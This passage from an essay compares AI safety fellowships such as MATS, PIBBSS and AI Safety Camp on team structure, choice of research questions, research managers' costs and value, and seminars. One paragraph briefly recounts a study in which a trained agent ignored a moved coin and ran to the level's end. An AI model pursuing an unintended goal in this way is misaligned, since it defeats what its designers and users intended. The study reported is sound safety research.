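With four solo projects, scoping takes half of the mentor's time, leaving each fellow an average of 30 minutes a week. With one team, the mentor has three and a half hours a week for the project, which is enough to read code and drafts as well as attend meetings. Alternatively, the mentor could spend two hours a week on the team and the other two supervising a second team.

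Real programs roughly follow the pattern in this example. AI Safety Hub's five supervisors guided 22 participants, or more than four each. MATS had about three fellows per mentor in winter 2023-24, when most fellows had their own projects. PIBBSS, which mostly pairs fellows and mentors one to one, had fewer than two fellows per mentor in 2023.

In a group meeting, though, a mentor may not notice that one fellow is lost. One mentor in the MATS winter program switched from group meetings to individual ones after a research manager passed on feedback from the fellows. The individual meetings presumably took more of the mentor's time.

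Coordination also takes up team members' time. If four people each spend an hour a day on it, they spend 240 hours in total over 12 weeks, an eighth of their working time. A fellow working alone spends none, though she may lose as much time to a bug that a teammate would have spotted.

Sharing a project also concentrates the risk. Suppose any question has a 40% chance of leading nowhere. Four fellows working alone will finish 2.4 projects on average, and the chance that all of them fail is less than 3%. A team of four has a 40% chance of leaving everyone without a result. If closer mentoring cuts that chance to 10%, the team's paper has to be worth about 2.7 solo papers to match the average output of four solo fellows. That's plausible, since the paper gets four times the labor, but the outcome depends heavily on choosing a good question at the start.

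### Ownership, credit and conflict

A fellow working alone can change the plan at any time without persuading anyone. She also makes every decision, from the choice of experiment to the wording of the abstract, and so gets practice at all of them. In a team, someone who is good at engineering may end up doing only engineering, because that's the fastest way to finish the paper.

Individual projects also make credit clearer, but team projects still help people get jobs. In Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, 14 of 20 alumni said they had listed their camp project on later applications, and two of them thought it had been crucial to getting grants or safety jobs. The sample was small, the camp's organizers commissioned the assessment, and Arb's directors are alumni of the camp, as the assessment discloses. Still, the alumni who listed their projects evidently thought employers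 would give them some credit for shared work.

Teams sometimes have internal conflicts. One MATS winter fellow credited a research manager with helping to resolve "major issues with group dynamics", and another praised a mentor's help with team dynamics. Arb Research found very few reports of negative experiences at AI Safety Camp, and those concerned how well the project had gone and how the team was organized.

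Disputes over credit are largely absent from these accounts, but that isn't good evidence that they are rare. A junior researcher who thinks a teammate took first authorship unfairly may still want a reference from the supervisor who allowed it, and so has little reason to complain in public. Organizers can prevent some of these disputes with little effort by having teams agree on the order of authors in the first week, revisit it halfway through, and state in the paper who did what.

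Pairs are a reasonable compromise. Neel Nanda's trainees for the winter program did a two-week research sprint in pairs, and Rocket and colleagues report that the pairs he accepted continued their sprint projects at MATS. By then they knew whether they could work together. Each fellow had someone to debug with and was still responsible for half a project. But a strong applicant with a badly matched partner may do worse in the sprint than she would alone.

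Fellows can also form partnerships after they arrive. In PIBBSS's 2023 cohort, two fellows wrote together about AI systems that represent themselves as having intentions. Each also worked on a separate project, so both would still have had work to present if the collaboration had failed.

### Teams led by a peer

AI Safety Camp has gone further than other programs in running teams without senior mentors. Its organizers look for people with a project idea and some research experience, such as a year of a PhD or a previous AI safety program, and help them recruit a team.

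*Apply to lead a project during the next virtual AI Safety Camp*, by the camp's two organizers, Linda and Remmelt, describes how projects and teams would be chosen for the camp that began in January 2024. Prospective research leads would submit proposals by early October. Everyone who applied on time would get at least one call about their proposal and about four weeks to improve it. The organizers would then judge the improved version on how it would make the world safer, whether a remote team could do it in three months, what harm it might cause, and whether the lead would follow through. They would publish the accepted projects, and other participants would apply to join particular ones. Each lead would interview applicants and choose a team by late December.

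Once the camp began, the lead guided the project and decided what to do when the plan failed. A team coordinator scheduled meetings and checked on people's progress. Both also did research like everyone else, and one person could fill both roles. Team members had to work at least five hours a week.

The organizers had practical reasons for this design. In a funding appeal, they said that reviewing team applications had taken more time than any other part of running the camp, and that reviewers often couldn't tell whether an applicant had the skills for a particular project. Leads usually knew whom they wanted to work with. The camp also no longer had to compete with other programs for established mentors.

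One concern is that inexperienced people are leading other inexperienced people. An organizer responded to this in the discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* by distinguishing a research lead from a mentor. A lead has to propose, plan and run a project, which the organizer considers much easier than general mentorship. The camp also requires leads to work on their own projects, which the organizer thinks largely makes up for their having less experience than mentors elsewhere.

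The format takes few staff to run. AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* (2024) reports that two staff members ran a camp for 159 participants. The main bottleneck was the time organizers needed to give individual feedback on proposals.

The 14 teams in 2023 had very different results. Some published papers or posts, and most planned to continue their work. One lead fell ill at the start and often had to put other commitments first. That team's 11 other members split their work into six projects on new ways of using language models. Their summary says they went "above and beyond", but GPT-4 wrote most of it, so the praise is weak evidence of how well they did. A smaller team investigated whether anyone could ever control highly advanced AI, and its members pursued separate inquiries, including one into what Islamic thought could contribute. They may have learned a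 lot, but they got few of the benefits of working as a team.

A lead's absence may do more damage than a mentor's, because the lead also plans the project and does part of the work. In 2024, AI Safety Camp allowed people to lead two projects but recommended against it. For 2026, it limited each person to one and required leads to spend at least ten hours a week on the camp. It didn't say whether particular failures had prompted the change.

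One participant later told the organizers that they regretted joining because they could have learned more by spending the time on something else. Other alumni in the same discussion said the camp had started their careers in AI safety, but the complaint points to a weakness of the format, since a participant's experience depends on one lead's plan. The organizers rejected only a fifth to a third of the proposals for the 2024 camp, depending on the subject, and listed not being selective enough among the ways the camp could fail. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Remmelt Ellen describes a plan to examine the assumptions behind proposals more rigorously when people apply.

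### From assigned questions to a fellow's own

SPAR fellows have the least say over the question because mentors propose the projects. Applicants interview for the ones they like and may have to accept an offer at short notice. They can take on several projects, although SPAR checks on anyone whose commitments total more than 30 hours a week. SPAR expects projects to take between 5 and 100 hours a week in total across everyone working on them.

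Anthropic's mentors also supply the ideas, but fellows hear the pitches after being admitted to the program and help shape the project they choose. A pitch may be only a suspicion that models behave badly in some situation, and the fellow must then work out what would count as bad behavior and how to test for it.

At LASR Labs, fellows spend the opening week, called week 0, comparing the proposed projects and studying the research agendas behind them and how each project might do good. At the end of the week they state their preferences, and LASR matches them into teams. Fellows don't write the proposals, and some may not get their first choice because each project needs three or four people, but they have to compare several questions on their merits before committing to one.

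MATS leaves the arrangement to its mentors. In a winter 2023-24 survey by Rocket and colleagues, fellows most often said that their mentor had "shaped" the research. Some mentors had more control and assigned a topic or offered a list. A group of mentors from New York University planned to lead separate projects with small teams, and told applicants they could pick one at the start of the program or propose their own if it interested a mentor.

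PIBBSS fellows often arrive with a question from another discipline. In 2023, a law professor worked on how courts could use liability to make AI companies pay for the risks they create. A researcher who had studied army ants investigated whether groups of language models might develop abilities that no single model has. Few AI safety mentors would have thought to assign either project, and fewer could have done the work themselves.

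### Better-aimed research or practice at choosing

Assigned questions save time. A fellow who spends three weeks of a 12-week program looking for a question loses a quarter of her research time, while LASR's week 0 is a thirteenth of its program. An experienced mentor also knows which ideas other people have already tried. One MATS winter fellow said that without their mentor's advice on directions, they would have done "waaaaay less valuable research".

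AI Safety Camp's history also gives some support to assigning questions. Its teams used to choose their own topics, and mentors mostly left the decisions to them. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* reports that some people picked poor projects and ran into trouble, and suggests that this may be why the organizers began taking projects from mentors instead. It also questions whether better topics would make up for any loss of enthusiasm. People had been glad to work on projects that excited them, and someone working for free in the evenings may not stay interested in another person's idea.

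Teams that set their own direction could also do well. AI Safety Camp describes an earlier edition in which three people trained an AI agent to collect a coin at the end of a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent still played well but pursued the wrong goal, ignoring the coin and running to the end of the level. An ICML workshop accepted their paper. Another team in that edition tried to divide neural networks into parts that would be easier to understand, but ran out of time before it could combine its results.

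The main argument for letting fellows choose their research questions is that they'll have to do it later. According to LASR Labs, hiring managers at safety organizations count research taste among the most important skills. A fellow who has only answered other people's questions may be an excellent research engineer but unprepared to lead a project.

Choosing one question in 12 weeks gives a fellow little practice at choosing questions, and the fellow may not learn whether the choice was good until long after the program ends. In LASR's week 0, fellows assess several questions in a few days, which probably gives them more practice at judging ideas but less at coming up with them. LASR could make the week more useful by asking fellows to write down how they expect each project to turn out. Twelve weeks later, they could compare their predictions with what the teams found. They would learn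 nothing about the projects that no team picked, but they would get feedback on several judgments instead of one.

Fellows can also develop judgment while working on an assigned question. One 2023 camp team started from its lead's plan to train a language model by rewarding it for winning debates against itself. The members asked whether winning a debate is a good sign of seeking the truth, tested the idea on their own benchmarks, and found fundamental problems with the plan. A mentor who assigns a question can encourage this kind of judgment by explaining why the question seems worth asking and what result would show that it isn't.

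### When freedom feels like neglect

Some MATS winter fellows wanted more direction than they got. One had a mentor who knew the project only at a high level. The fellow thought this was great for "intellectual freedom and exploration" but would have liked the mentor to be more involved, and got help from another fellow and a research manager instead. A second fellow had two mentors. One wanted the fellow to just write code and not think about the bigger picture, while the other left the direction so open that the fellow felt "mostly on my own".

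Rocket and colleagues don't say how many fellows felt this way, but fellows rated their mentors 8.1 out of 10 on average, so it probably wasn't most of them. The first fellow liked the freedom but lacked someone to discuss the details with. The second had too little freedom from one mentor and too little guidance from the other. Neither complaint is clearly about having to choose a question. Organizers can set freedom and guidance separately. A mentor can let a fellow pick almost any topic and still ask hard questions about it every week, or can assign a topic and then give little guidance.

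The reports on PIBBSS are the best evidence about fellows who can work independently. Nora and Dusan (2024) ran the 2023 program, which had 18 fellows and 11 mentors. A handful of the fellows pursued their own research without a mentor. Nora and Dusan allowed this only if they were excited about the proposed direction and had enough evidence that the person could work independently. They concluded that the arrangement had essentially worked well and could help with the shortage of mentors.

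Several fellows who had mentors hardly seemed to need them. One mentor said that in their meetings, the fellow mostly reported the week's findings and the mentor encouraged him to carry on. This fellow had turned the mentor's general enthusiasm for combining neuroscience with interpretability into several project ideas, then picked one of the most promising and carried it out. Another mentor gave a fellow nearly all the credit for a project that went about as well as the mentor could have hoped.

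But these were experienced researchers. The typical PIBBSS fellow in 2023 had finished or was finishing a PhD, and fellows averaged about three years more research experience than the previous year's cohort. Nora and Dusan were also judging a program they had designed. Their results are a good reason to trust a postdoc with her own question, but they don't show that a software engineer who has never written a paper would do as well.

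Even experienced researchers can misjudge how well their expertise will transfer. One 2023 fellow learned only by trying that methods from computational neuroscience don't carry over to AI models one to one, and that some may not be useful at all. A mentor who knew both fields might have predicted this, but PIBBSS exists partly because few such mentors are available.

The 2024 cohort was more senior still, which PIBBSS says made the research more sophisticated and complete. Six of the eight mentors who rated their project's outcome gave it at least 7 out of 10. Two of the fellows, for example, had skills that would have taken a typical newcomer years to acquire. One, with a background in biomedical research, studied the features that an interpretability method finds inside language models and discovered patterns in how they appear together. The other, a mathematician from the University of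 Toronto, worked on a theory of how models learn.

After its 2024 program, PIBBSS concluded that it needed to provide more technical support for experiments, which suggests that fellows from other fields may lack technical experience. A fellow might know a great deal about evolution or geometry but have never trained a language model. PIBBSS also wanted a better balance of research directions, which it considers its usual strength. The 2024 projects had more to do with current machine learning systems than the 2023 projects did, which made them easier for other safety researchers to use. But a program that recruits ecologists and philosophers for their unusual questions loses some of that benefit if they all study the same models as everyone else.

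### Matching the arrangement to the fellow

Someone like Ruth, who works in payments and has never done research, would probably do best with an assigned question at first, especially if she can work only in the evenings. She can't yet tell a good question from a bad one, and at ten hours a week she could spend half the program finding out whether hers is good. If she also tends to lose momentum when working alone, a SPAR project with several mentees would suit her.

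An experienced engineer who is new to AI safety can handle a looser arrangement. Anthropic's pitches suit someone who can build an experiment quickly but doesn't know which experiments safety researchers need. LASR's week 0 is better for someone who hasn't settled on a research area and is willing to let a team's preferences outweigh her own. LASR is a poor fit for someone who badly wants to pursue a particular idea.

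Someone with an idea and some research experience, but no mentor who shares their interest, could lead a project at AI Safety Camp. They would get practice at planning, interviewing and managing people, which few other fellowships offer at that stage. They would need to enjoy that work, because it would take up much of the camp's three months.

Late-stage PhD students and professors gain the least from an assigned question and have the most to offer if they choose their own. They may still need an engineer to help with experiments and a safety researcher to tell them if someone has already answered their question.

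Organizers can also give the same fellow more freedom over time. MATS does this to some extent by giving fellows increasing autonomy from their mentors during the extension. A program could start everyone on a small assigned question for three or four weeks, then invite those who had done well to propose the next one. By then the mentor would have seen them work and have a better idea of who could manage alone.

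## What research managers add

A MATS fellow may talk to her mentor for only half an hour a week. *Advice for budding research managers/coaches after 6 months at MATS* gives this as the default, though MATS tells applicants to expect at least an hour. Its author, a MATS research manager, says the mentor and fellow discuss only the research she has done and what she should do next. The research manager helps with everything else, including job applications, arguments with collaborators, and bad sleep. The author prefers the title "research coach" and warns that "research manager" means different things in different places.

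### From optional coaching to weekly reports

MATS first offered staff help of this kind in winter 2022-23, as a coaching service called Scholar Support. Fellows could book individual sessions on planning, productivity, communication or careers. According to the summer 2023 retrospective, 49 of the 60 fellows in the summer cohort used it, for an average of 3.4 hours each over the program. The coaches rarely met mentors, and two fellows with the same mentor might see different coaches.

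Rocket and colleagues describe how MATS tried mandatory weekly meetings between a staff member and each of the mentor Ethan Perez's fellows during an extension in London in autumn 2023. The staff member asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much computing power the fellow was using and needed, and whether the fellow had any feedback for Perez. Perez received a weekly summary of the answers. He said the notes added "almost all of the value" of his own individual check-ins, and wished they had started sooner.

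A mentor who has read such a report can start the meeting by discussing the problem instead of spending ten minutes identifying it. Having one manager for the whole stream also helps. If two fellows each say they couldn't follow the mentor's comments on their plans, a manager who hears both complaints will suspect that the comments are unclear, whereas two separate coaches might each conclude that their fellow needs to ask better questions.

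MATS made research management its standard service that winter. Fellows' ratings hardly changed:

| Fellows' answers | Scholar Support (summer 2023) | Research management (winter 2023-24) |
|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood of recommending it | 7.9 out of 10 | 7.9 out of 10 |
| Average gain in productive hours | 22 | 21 |
| Median value | $750 | $1,000 |
| Average value | $3,705 | $1,711 |

A few very large answers probably explain the high summer average, and the two surveys may have counted nonusers differently. Still, fellows seem to have got about as much from the old coaching as from the new meetings. Mentors probably benefited most from the change, since they now heard regularly from someone who talked to all their fellows.

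### What the meetings were worth and what they cost

Of the 56 fellows who answered the final winter survey, 92% had met a research manager at least once. Mentors gave an average of 7.7 out of 10 for how likely they were to recommend the service. All who answered wanted to keep working with a research manager, and only one asked for a different person.

Fellows' answers to MATS's question about a grant of equal value had a median of $1,000 and totaled $95,810. Mentors' answers had a median of $3,000 and totaled $88,000, although only about 15 mentors answered. The combined total was $183,810, or about $3,300 per fellow.

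Rocket and colleagues don't say what research managers cost, but other sources allow a rough estimate. Cameron Holmes, who managed fellows at MATS in London, reports in *About my Job* (2025) that each fellow needed about half an hour of meetings a week and another hour of follow-up, such as commenting on drafts. In spring 2025, MATS offered research managers $48 to $82 an hour.

| | How the figure is calculated | Total |
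|---|---|---|
| Cost of direct work only | 56 fellows, 1.5 hours a week each, for 10 weeks | $40,000 to $69,000 |
| Cost of full-time staff | One manager per 12 fellows for 10 weeks, plus 25% for benefits | $112,000 to $191,000 |
| Value stated by fellows and mentors | Sum of all answers | $184,000 |

The second estimate is more realistic, because managers also run events, prepare for milestones and maintain the program's systems, and MATS has to pay them for all of it. But MATS would need some of that work done even if nobody managed fellows, so the cost of research management is between the two estimates. The 12 fellows per manager is a guess. *Research Manager, AI Governance*, an AI-generated summary of a part-time job in London, gives a load of 8 to 14.

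If people's answers about hypothetical grants are reliable, these figures suggest that research management was worth at least roughly what it cost, and perhaps several times as much. The margin may be smaller now. MATS's *Research Manager* (2026) advertises a salary of $130,000 to $180,000 a year in Berkeley. At the middle of that range, with the same allowance for benefits, ten weeks of a manager's time costs about $37,000. That is $3,100 per fellow if the manager has 12 fellows, or $4,700 if the manager has eight.

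### Why the hours and dollars don't match

The median fellow reported getting 10% more done because of research management, and so did the median mentor. When MATS asked about productive hours instead, the median gain was 10 hours for fellows and four for mentors.

For fellows, these answers are hard to reconcile. Ten full-time weeks are about 400 hours, so 10% more work should be worth about 40 hours, not 10. Managers may help fellows get more done without working longer, for example by talking them out of a pointless experiment. Some respondents may also have said "10" because they didn't know the answer.

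The dollar figures don't match the hours either. Dividing fellows' total valuation by the 1,200 hours they gained gives $80 an hour, while their stipend was $30 an hour. For mentors, the same calculation gives almost $680. Mentors' higher pay may account for much of the gap between the two groups, but extra hours can't explain all of the valuations, since some people who reported none still named a grant. They presumably valued something else, such as encouragement or career advice.

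Rocket and colleagues also calculate hourly values for only the people who gained hours, and get $160 for fellows and $690 for mentors. The $160 is double the $80 for all fellows, even though leaving out people who named a sum but no hours should lower the rate. The researchers probably calculated a rate for each person and then averaged the rates. A fellow who named $1,000 and two hours would then count as $500 an hour, and a few such answers could double the average.

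An organizer who wants to justify hiring managers should therefore use either the grants or the hours, because adding the monetary value of the hours to the grants would count much of the same benefit twice.

### Who gets little from a manager

One winter fellow, an experienced researcher on a solo project, didn't need a manager to stay on track. The manager's ideas for the research plan were useful, but the fellow thought the other meetings weren't a great use of time. In their write-up of research management at ERA's 2023 program, part of the series *Insights of an ERA*, Räuker and Futerman found that a manager's value to a fellow probably depended on how available the mentor was, how well the manager knew the subject, and how much support the fellow felt they needed.

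MATS asked the winter fellows how much of their research manager's value their mentor could have provided in the same amount of time, and whether the mentor would have been willing to. About 7% of fellows, or roughly four people, thought their mentor probably or certainly would have stepped in and done the work better, so having a manager may have been worse for them than having none.

All the mentors who answered thought they could have provided some of the research manager's value themselves, and 43% thought they probably or almost certainly would have spent the time to do so. In those mentors' streams, the manager may have done more to save the mentor work than to give the fellow help they would otherwise have lacked.

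The most common doubt among mentors was about expertise. Of those with a manager, 40% suggested that the manager could have more research experience. Some of ERA's fellows also saw their managers' lack of seniority as a drawback. Most fellows found their mentor considerably more valuable than their manager for discussing the content of their research, though for some the manager's input profoundly shaped the project.

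Holmes thinks managers don't always need a deep technical understanding, and that he can often help by asking about priorities, collaborators and doubts while treating the work as "The Project With Alice". This is plausible for a fellow who is avoiding a difficult email, but less so for one whose experiment can't answer her question. Holmes warns that a manager who offers too much support and too little criticism early on can let a fellow run uninformative experiments, and says pushing back takes him conscious effort.

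MATS responded by making research experience a key factor in hiring. Its staff page now lists about 30 research managers, at least eleven of them with doctorates. Many come from other fields, such as neuroscience and nanotechnology, and their colleagues include a former diplomat, an actuary and a data analyst from a baseball team. The current job advertisement still accepts experience managing people or projects in place of technical research experience. That may be reasonable, since one mentor who had no manager that winter expected managers to handle personal conflicts and productivity problems better than the mentor would.

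### What a fellow will tell a manager

Suppose a fellow has spent nine days on a bug and suspects she misunderstood the project from the start. Her mentor could probably clear this up in five minutes. But the mentor will also decide whether to endorse her for an extension and may later write her a reference, so she says things are going fine. MATS had noticed this reluctance before it introduced research managers. Weekly meetings with a research manager are standard, so she doesn't have to ask for help, and attending doesn't make her look weak.

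The survey answers suggest that this worked for some fellows. One said that the most useful thing about their manager was having someone they could "safely talk with" about dilemmas and confusions. A mentor reported that when small problems or dissatisfaction were raised with the manager, they could deal with them at the next meeting instead of noticing them much later or not at all.

These two benefits conflict because the fellow wants a confidant and the mentor wants information. Another mentor was glad to have a check on anything the fellow "doesn't say directly to me, but that I should know", though the fellow may have had a reason for not saying it. MATS planned from the start to get fellows' consent before summarizing their situation for mentors, and Holmes removes sensitive material from his notes before passing them on. Managers also tell MATS how engaged fellows are, and MATS decides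 who gets an extension, so a manager is not completely separate from the people who assess the fellow.

Programs could require managers to show fellows each report before sending it to the mentor. That would take a few minutes a week, and fellows would know what they can say in confidence. The manager could still encourage Ruth to tell the mentor about the bug, perhaps as a question at the next meeting instead of a confession.

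MATS has separate *community health* staff for more personal problems. In winter 2023-24, a community manager helped fellows with conflicts, including those with mentors, gave emotional support, and referred people to health services. Rocket and colleagues believe that programs should keep this work separate from evaluation when appropriate, so that asking for help can't count against anyone.

Two-thirds of fellows met the community manager just once, and the median fellow gained no productive hours from the service. But the total gain was 170 hours, so a few fellows must have benefited a lot. One fellow said the community manager noticed that they were overworked and told them to take a break. Others never needed help but liked knowing it was available.

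Community health costs less than research management because one person can look after a whole cohort. MATS's *Community Manager (Berkeley)* offers $44 to $58 an hour, so ten full-time weeks cost around $20,000, or a little over $300 for each of 63 fellows. An average over the cohort is a poor way to judge this service, though, because keeping one fellow from dropping out or burning out might justify the expense. A survey of people who finished the program is unlikely to show that benefit.

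The two roles overlap. Some fellows valued their research manager mainly for emotional support, and one said this support had especially helped a struggling colleague in the same stream. A small program that can't afford to fill both roles could have the research manager provide most of this support, but it would still need someone outside the stream to help fellows whose problem is with their mentor or research manager.

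### Why managers mattered more during extensions

MATS found that research management helped fellows more during the spring 2024 extension than during the core phase, largely because mentors were less involved and fellows had to be more independent. By then most fellows were writing papers, and managers could help them work toward conference deadlines. MATS expanded its London research management team to two full-time positions for the extension and offered research management to all 36 fellows by default.

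The evidence comes from interviews and surveys that covered at most half the cohort, but the explanation makes sense. In the core phase, a fellow who stops making progress has peers around her and a milestone coming up. During an extension, she may be working from home and hearing from her mentor every two weeks, so the manager may be the only person who notices she is stuck.

Junior fellows who had seldom worked with a manager needed this help most but were unsure what to ask for, and MATS concluded that managers should be more direct with them. Fellows also asked for more active contact, so that nobody would "fall through the cracks". In one case, new fellows were extending a former fellow's research, but nobody had introduced them to that fellow at the start. A manager who keeps track of past projects could easily have made the introduction by email.

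### How other programs use the role

A research manager's work depends on what else the program provides. ERA chooses fellows before they have mentors, so in 2023 its managers helped select fellows, refine their proposals and find people to supervise them. Once the program began, managers spent 1.5 to 4.5 hours a week on each fellow, judging by the ranges Räuker and Futerman give for meetings, feedback and informal conversations. The lower figure matches Holmes's. At 4.5 hours per fellow, a manager with no other duties could support at most eight or nine fellows.

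For its early 2025 cohort, Pivotal Research sought managers who specialised in AI governance, technical safety and biosecurity to help choose fellows and pair them with mentors. Pivotal's applicants now apply to particular mentors, so the managers have less matching to do. Pivotal offered the 2025 managers £42,000 a year for full-time work, while MATS advertises £85,000 to £130,000 for managers in London. Unless Pivotal has since raised its pay considerably, it probably can't attract people with as much research experience.

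Astra fellows also meet a research manager every week. Because other Constellation staff help with jobs and new organizations, the manager can spend less time on mock interviews and more on research. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream*, a few fellows will do independent research, and these fellows will probably depend on their managers the most.

LASR Labs gets some of the same benefits from its teams. When a fellow is stuck, the two or three teammates waiting for her part of the work soon find out. They can also read her code, which many managers can't. But teammates can't easily settle a dispute that involves all of them, while a manager from outside the team might.

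Another team program, MARS, does use research managers. A former MARS manager who had six groups argues in *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* that the job is a quick way to learn how research teams succeed and fail. The article describes a typical load as five groups, each with a mentor and three or four fellows. Meeting each group for half an hour a week takes two and a half hours, while meeting the 15 to 20 fellows separately would take at least seven and a half. But a fellow may not want to describe her doubts about the project in front of her teammates.

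### More fellows per mentor, or more help for each

If managers save mentors time, mentors might be able to supervise more people. Rocket and colleagues expect this to happen in a better-funded program. In winter 2023-24 it mostly couldn't happen, because funding limited the program more than mentors' time did.

The time savings were also small. The average mentor gained 8.9 productive hours over ten weeks, while the median fellow communicated with their mentor for 20 hours over the same period. The mentors who answered gained 130 hours in total. That would have been enough to supervise six or seven more fellows, about a tenth of the cohort, if mentors had spent the time on new fellows instead of their own research.

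Managers could make more difference if a program designed mentoring around them from the start. A mentor with four hours a week can give two fellows two hours each. If the mentor sees each fellow for half an hour and a manager provides the rest of the support, the same four hours are enough for eight fellows. But each fellow then gets a quarter as much expert advice, and managers who don't know the research area can't make up the difference. This arrangement would suit fellows with clear questions and good technical skills better than those still looking for a question.

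The same article reports Kidd's view that the field also doesn't have enough good managers. Its author urges researchers who haven't found a full-time job to take the role for three months, while admitting that they would have to put their own research aside and might find the work emotionally taxing. As programs grow, they also need people to supervise the managers. MATS's *Senior Research Manager* describes a role that starts with supervising three or four other managers. When Holmes took on such duties, he had to halve the number of fellows he managed.

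At the winter program's rate, a manager who covers five streams frees about 45 hours of mentor time, enough for two more fellows. A capable researcher could supervise two fellows directly in a small part of a working week, though perhaps not as well as a senior mentor would. So the main reason to hire that person as a manager is the help they would give the 15 or so fellows already in those streams.

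## Seminars, workshops and required milestones

Organizers schedule seminars, workshops and milestones for the whole cohort, while a research manager can adapt to each fellow. The scheduled activities take time away from fellows' projects, so organizers have to decide how much of the fellows' time to schedule.

In winter 2023-24, a MATS fellow who did everything on the schedule would have spent roughly this long on it:

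| Activity | Basis | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Seven strategy discussions | Half a day each, with reading | 28 |
| 12 seminars and five workshops | One hour each | 17 |
| Research plan | Writing time | 5 to 8 |
| Symposium talk | Preparation time | 3 to 4 |
| Two-day symposium | Five hours a day | 10 |

The total is 63 to 67 hours, about a sixth of a ten-week program. The times for the plan and the symposium come from MATS's *Research Plan* (2024) and *Scholar Symposium Talk* (2023), which are instructions to other cohorts. One winter fellow estimated that a discussion and its reading took about half a day. The estimate of one hour for each seminar or workshop is a guess.

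### The case for breadth

MATS introduced the strategy discussions partly because fellows can work carefully for ten weeks without asking whether their question matters. When alumni reviewed the summer 2023 research plans, they found fellows much better at planning their research than at explaining how it would make AI safer. MATS wanted the discussions to help fellows choose more important questions, notice when their work could do harm, and find blind spots in their thinking.

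The discussions replaced a preparatory course, Alignment 201, which many fellows had skipped. Rocket and colleagues report that only about 15% of the summer fellows attended all of the course's four discussion groups. Two fellows rated their knowledge of the field lower at the end of the program than just after the course. In the comments on *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, an organizer guessed that they had forgotten some of the fast-paced material.

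In the new format, groups met for 60 to 90 minutes a week to discuss questions such as how hard alignment is and which government measures would reduce the risk. Fellows took part unless they opted out. The median fellow attended four of the seven sessions, though MATS had called the last one highly optional. Afterward, 51% said they would have preferred fewer sessions, and another 6% many fewer.

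One fellow found the discussions basic for anyone who already read LessWrong. Another wanted harder technical readings, and many wanted stronger discussion leaders. Two said they would have discussed some of the same topics in ordinary conversation. But one fellow liked the random groups because they brought in people who rarely talked about anything except AI safety.

The most serious complaint was about deadlines. One fellow said it became much harder to find half a day for a discussion as deadlines approached, and suggested moving the sessions toward the start of the program. The readings were also long. MATS estimated that those for the week on research priorities took more than two hours, excluding optional readings.

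There's some evidence that the discussions helped. The median winter research plan got 32 of 40 points for its theory of change, the same as for its planned activities, whereas the summer reviewers had seen a clear gap between the two. But MATS also ran a workshop on theories of change that winter, and a different group of alumni did the grading.

For summer 2024, MATS cut the series to five weeks and picked a few core readings for each week. The essential reading on governance fell from 67 minutes to 25. MATS also planned to make the discussions opt-in. This saves time for fellows who wouldn't benefit, but those who have never thought about how their research would help may be the least likely to sign up.

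Holding most sessions early seems better. In the first two weeks, many fellows are still choosing a question, and a good discussion could change their choice. A fellow who becomes convinced in week seven that her project doesn't matter has little time to start another.

### Seminars

MATS held 23 seminars in the eight-week summer program and 12 in the ten-week winter program. Winter fellows rated the seminars 6.8 out of 10 on average, according to Rocket and colleagues. A third of the ratings came from fellows who found the seminar better than they expected, and 23% from fellows who found it worse. The surveys were optional and covered only fellows who had chosen to attend, so the average is probably a little high.

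The scale is also odd because its two ends measure different things. A 1 meant the seminar wasn't worth attending, and a 10 meant it had significantly changed the fellow's research interests or priorities. A fellow who learned a method and used it the next morning might therefore give the seminar a 7. A seminar that deserved a 10 could even be unwelcome in week nine, when a change in priorities could disrupt the fellow's project.

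The median fellow thought seminars and strategy discussions each provided a small portion of the program's value. But a seminar took about an hour and a discussion took half a day, so seminars were probably the better use of time.

MATS now holds two or three seminars and workshops a week, up from an average of fewer than two in winter 2023-24 but down from four the summer before. Fellows can also organize their own. That winter, they invited three outside speakers and ran a career planning workshop. These events took little staff time, and at least some fellows clearly wanted them.

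### Neel Nanda's training phase

Nanda teaches much more before his fellows start their main projects. In the first three weeks of his late 2023 remote training, the 30 trainees watched him do research live, attended lectures on interpretability methods, read papers together, debated whether the field was useful, and programmed in pairs. They spent the last two weeks on the paired research sprint, which was Nanda's main basis for choosing the ten who continued.

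This has a clear teaching advantage over seminars because trainees use what they've learned within days. Itamar Pres, who trained in summer 2023, wrote almost a year later that the paper critiques and research walkthroughs had both built confidence and sharpened skepticism. MATS chose that testimonial, but the claim is believable given the format.

Trainees who don't reach the research phase still spend a lot of time in the program. *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* describes a 2025 version with about 32 trainees and eight places in the research phase. Trainees first spend three weeks part-time, then do a two-week full-time sprint. If part-time means 20 hours a week and full-time means 40, each trainee spends 140 hours, and the 24 who leave spend about 3,360 hours in total. The eight who stay spend 3,840 hours in total during the 12-week research phase. If the other 24 got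 nothing from the training, this would be a very wasteful way to select eight people.

Nanda reports that the median participant considers the training phase 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. Among those in the summer 2025 cohort who didn't continue with him, five found other MATS mentors through the training, and he helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. These groups may overlap, but probably at least a third of the people he turned down left with a paper or another mentor.

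Trainees who clear their calendars for the full program also risk being left without plans if they aren't selected for the research phase, and the program's dates determine how long they have to make new ones. In 2023, the training ended on December 22 and the research phase began on January 8, so anyone who wasn't selected had at most 17 days to find another plan for the winter. For summer 2026, the training ended on March 6, decisions came in mid-March, and the research phase began on June 1 (Ha, 2025, *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*). That left about 11 weeks, long enough to apply for Pivotal's summer program. But it was too late to apply to other MATS mentors, because MATS had closed its general application on January 18, before the training started.

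Twenty-four trainees received $4,800 each in 2023, but 15 other participants got no stipend because funds were short. All of Nanda's trainees are now paid, which makes two weeks away from a job easier to justify. He warns applicants that some people find the competition very stressful and that the phase is largely self-directed. Someone who needs a fixed timetable could get little from the phase, even if they would do well in an ordinary course.

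### Practical skills and AI-assisted research

About five months after the spring 2024 extension, MATS looked into which technical skills fellows had struggled with. Few had trouble with basic programming, but research methods and the details of training models were common problems. Fellows wished they'd had help with storing and managing experimental results, keeping software environments consistent across a team, and using reinforcement learning (training by reward) on language models.

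Engineering practices are a dull subject for a seminar, but fellows who don't know them can waste a lot of work. A fellow who runs 40 experiments in the core phase without recording the settings may have to repeat many of them when she writes the paper. MATS found that workshops on engineering practices and on Hydra, a tool for managing experiment settings, had proved useful later. Fellows might not have known that right after the workshops, so ratings collected on the day could undervalue them.

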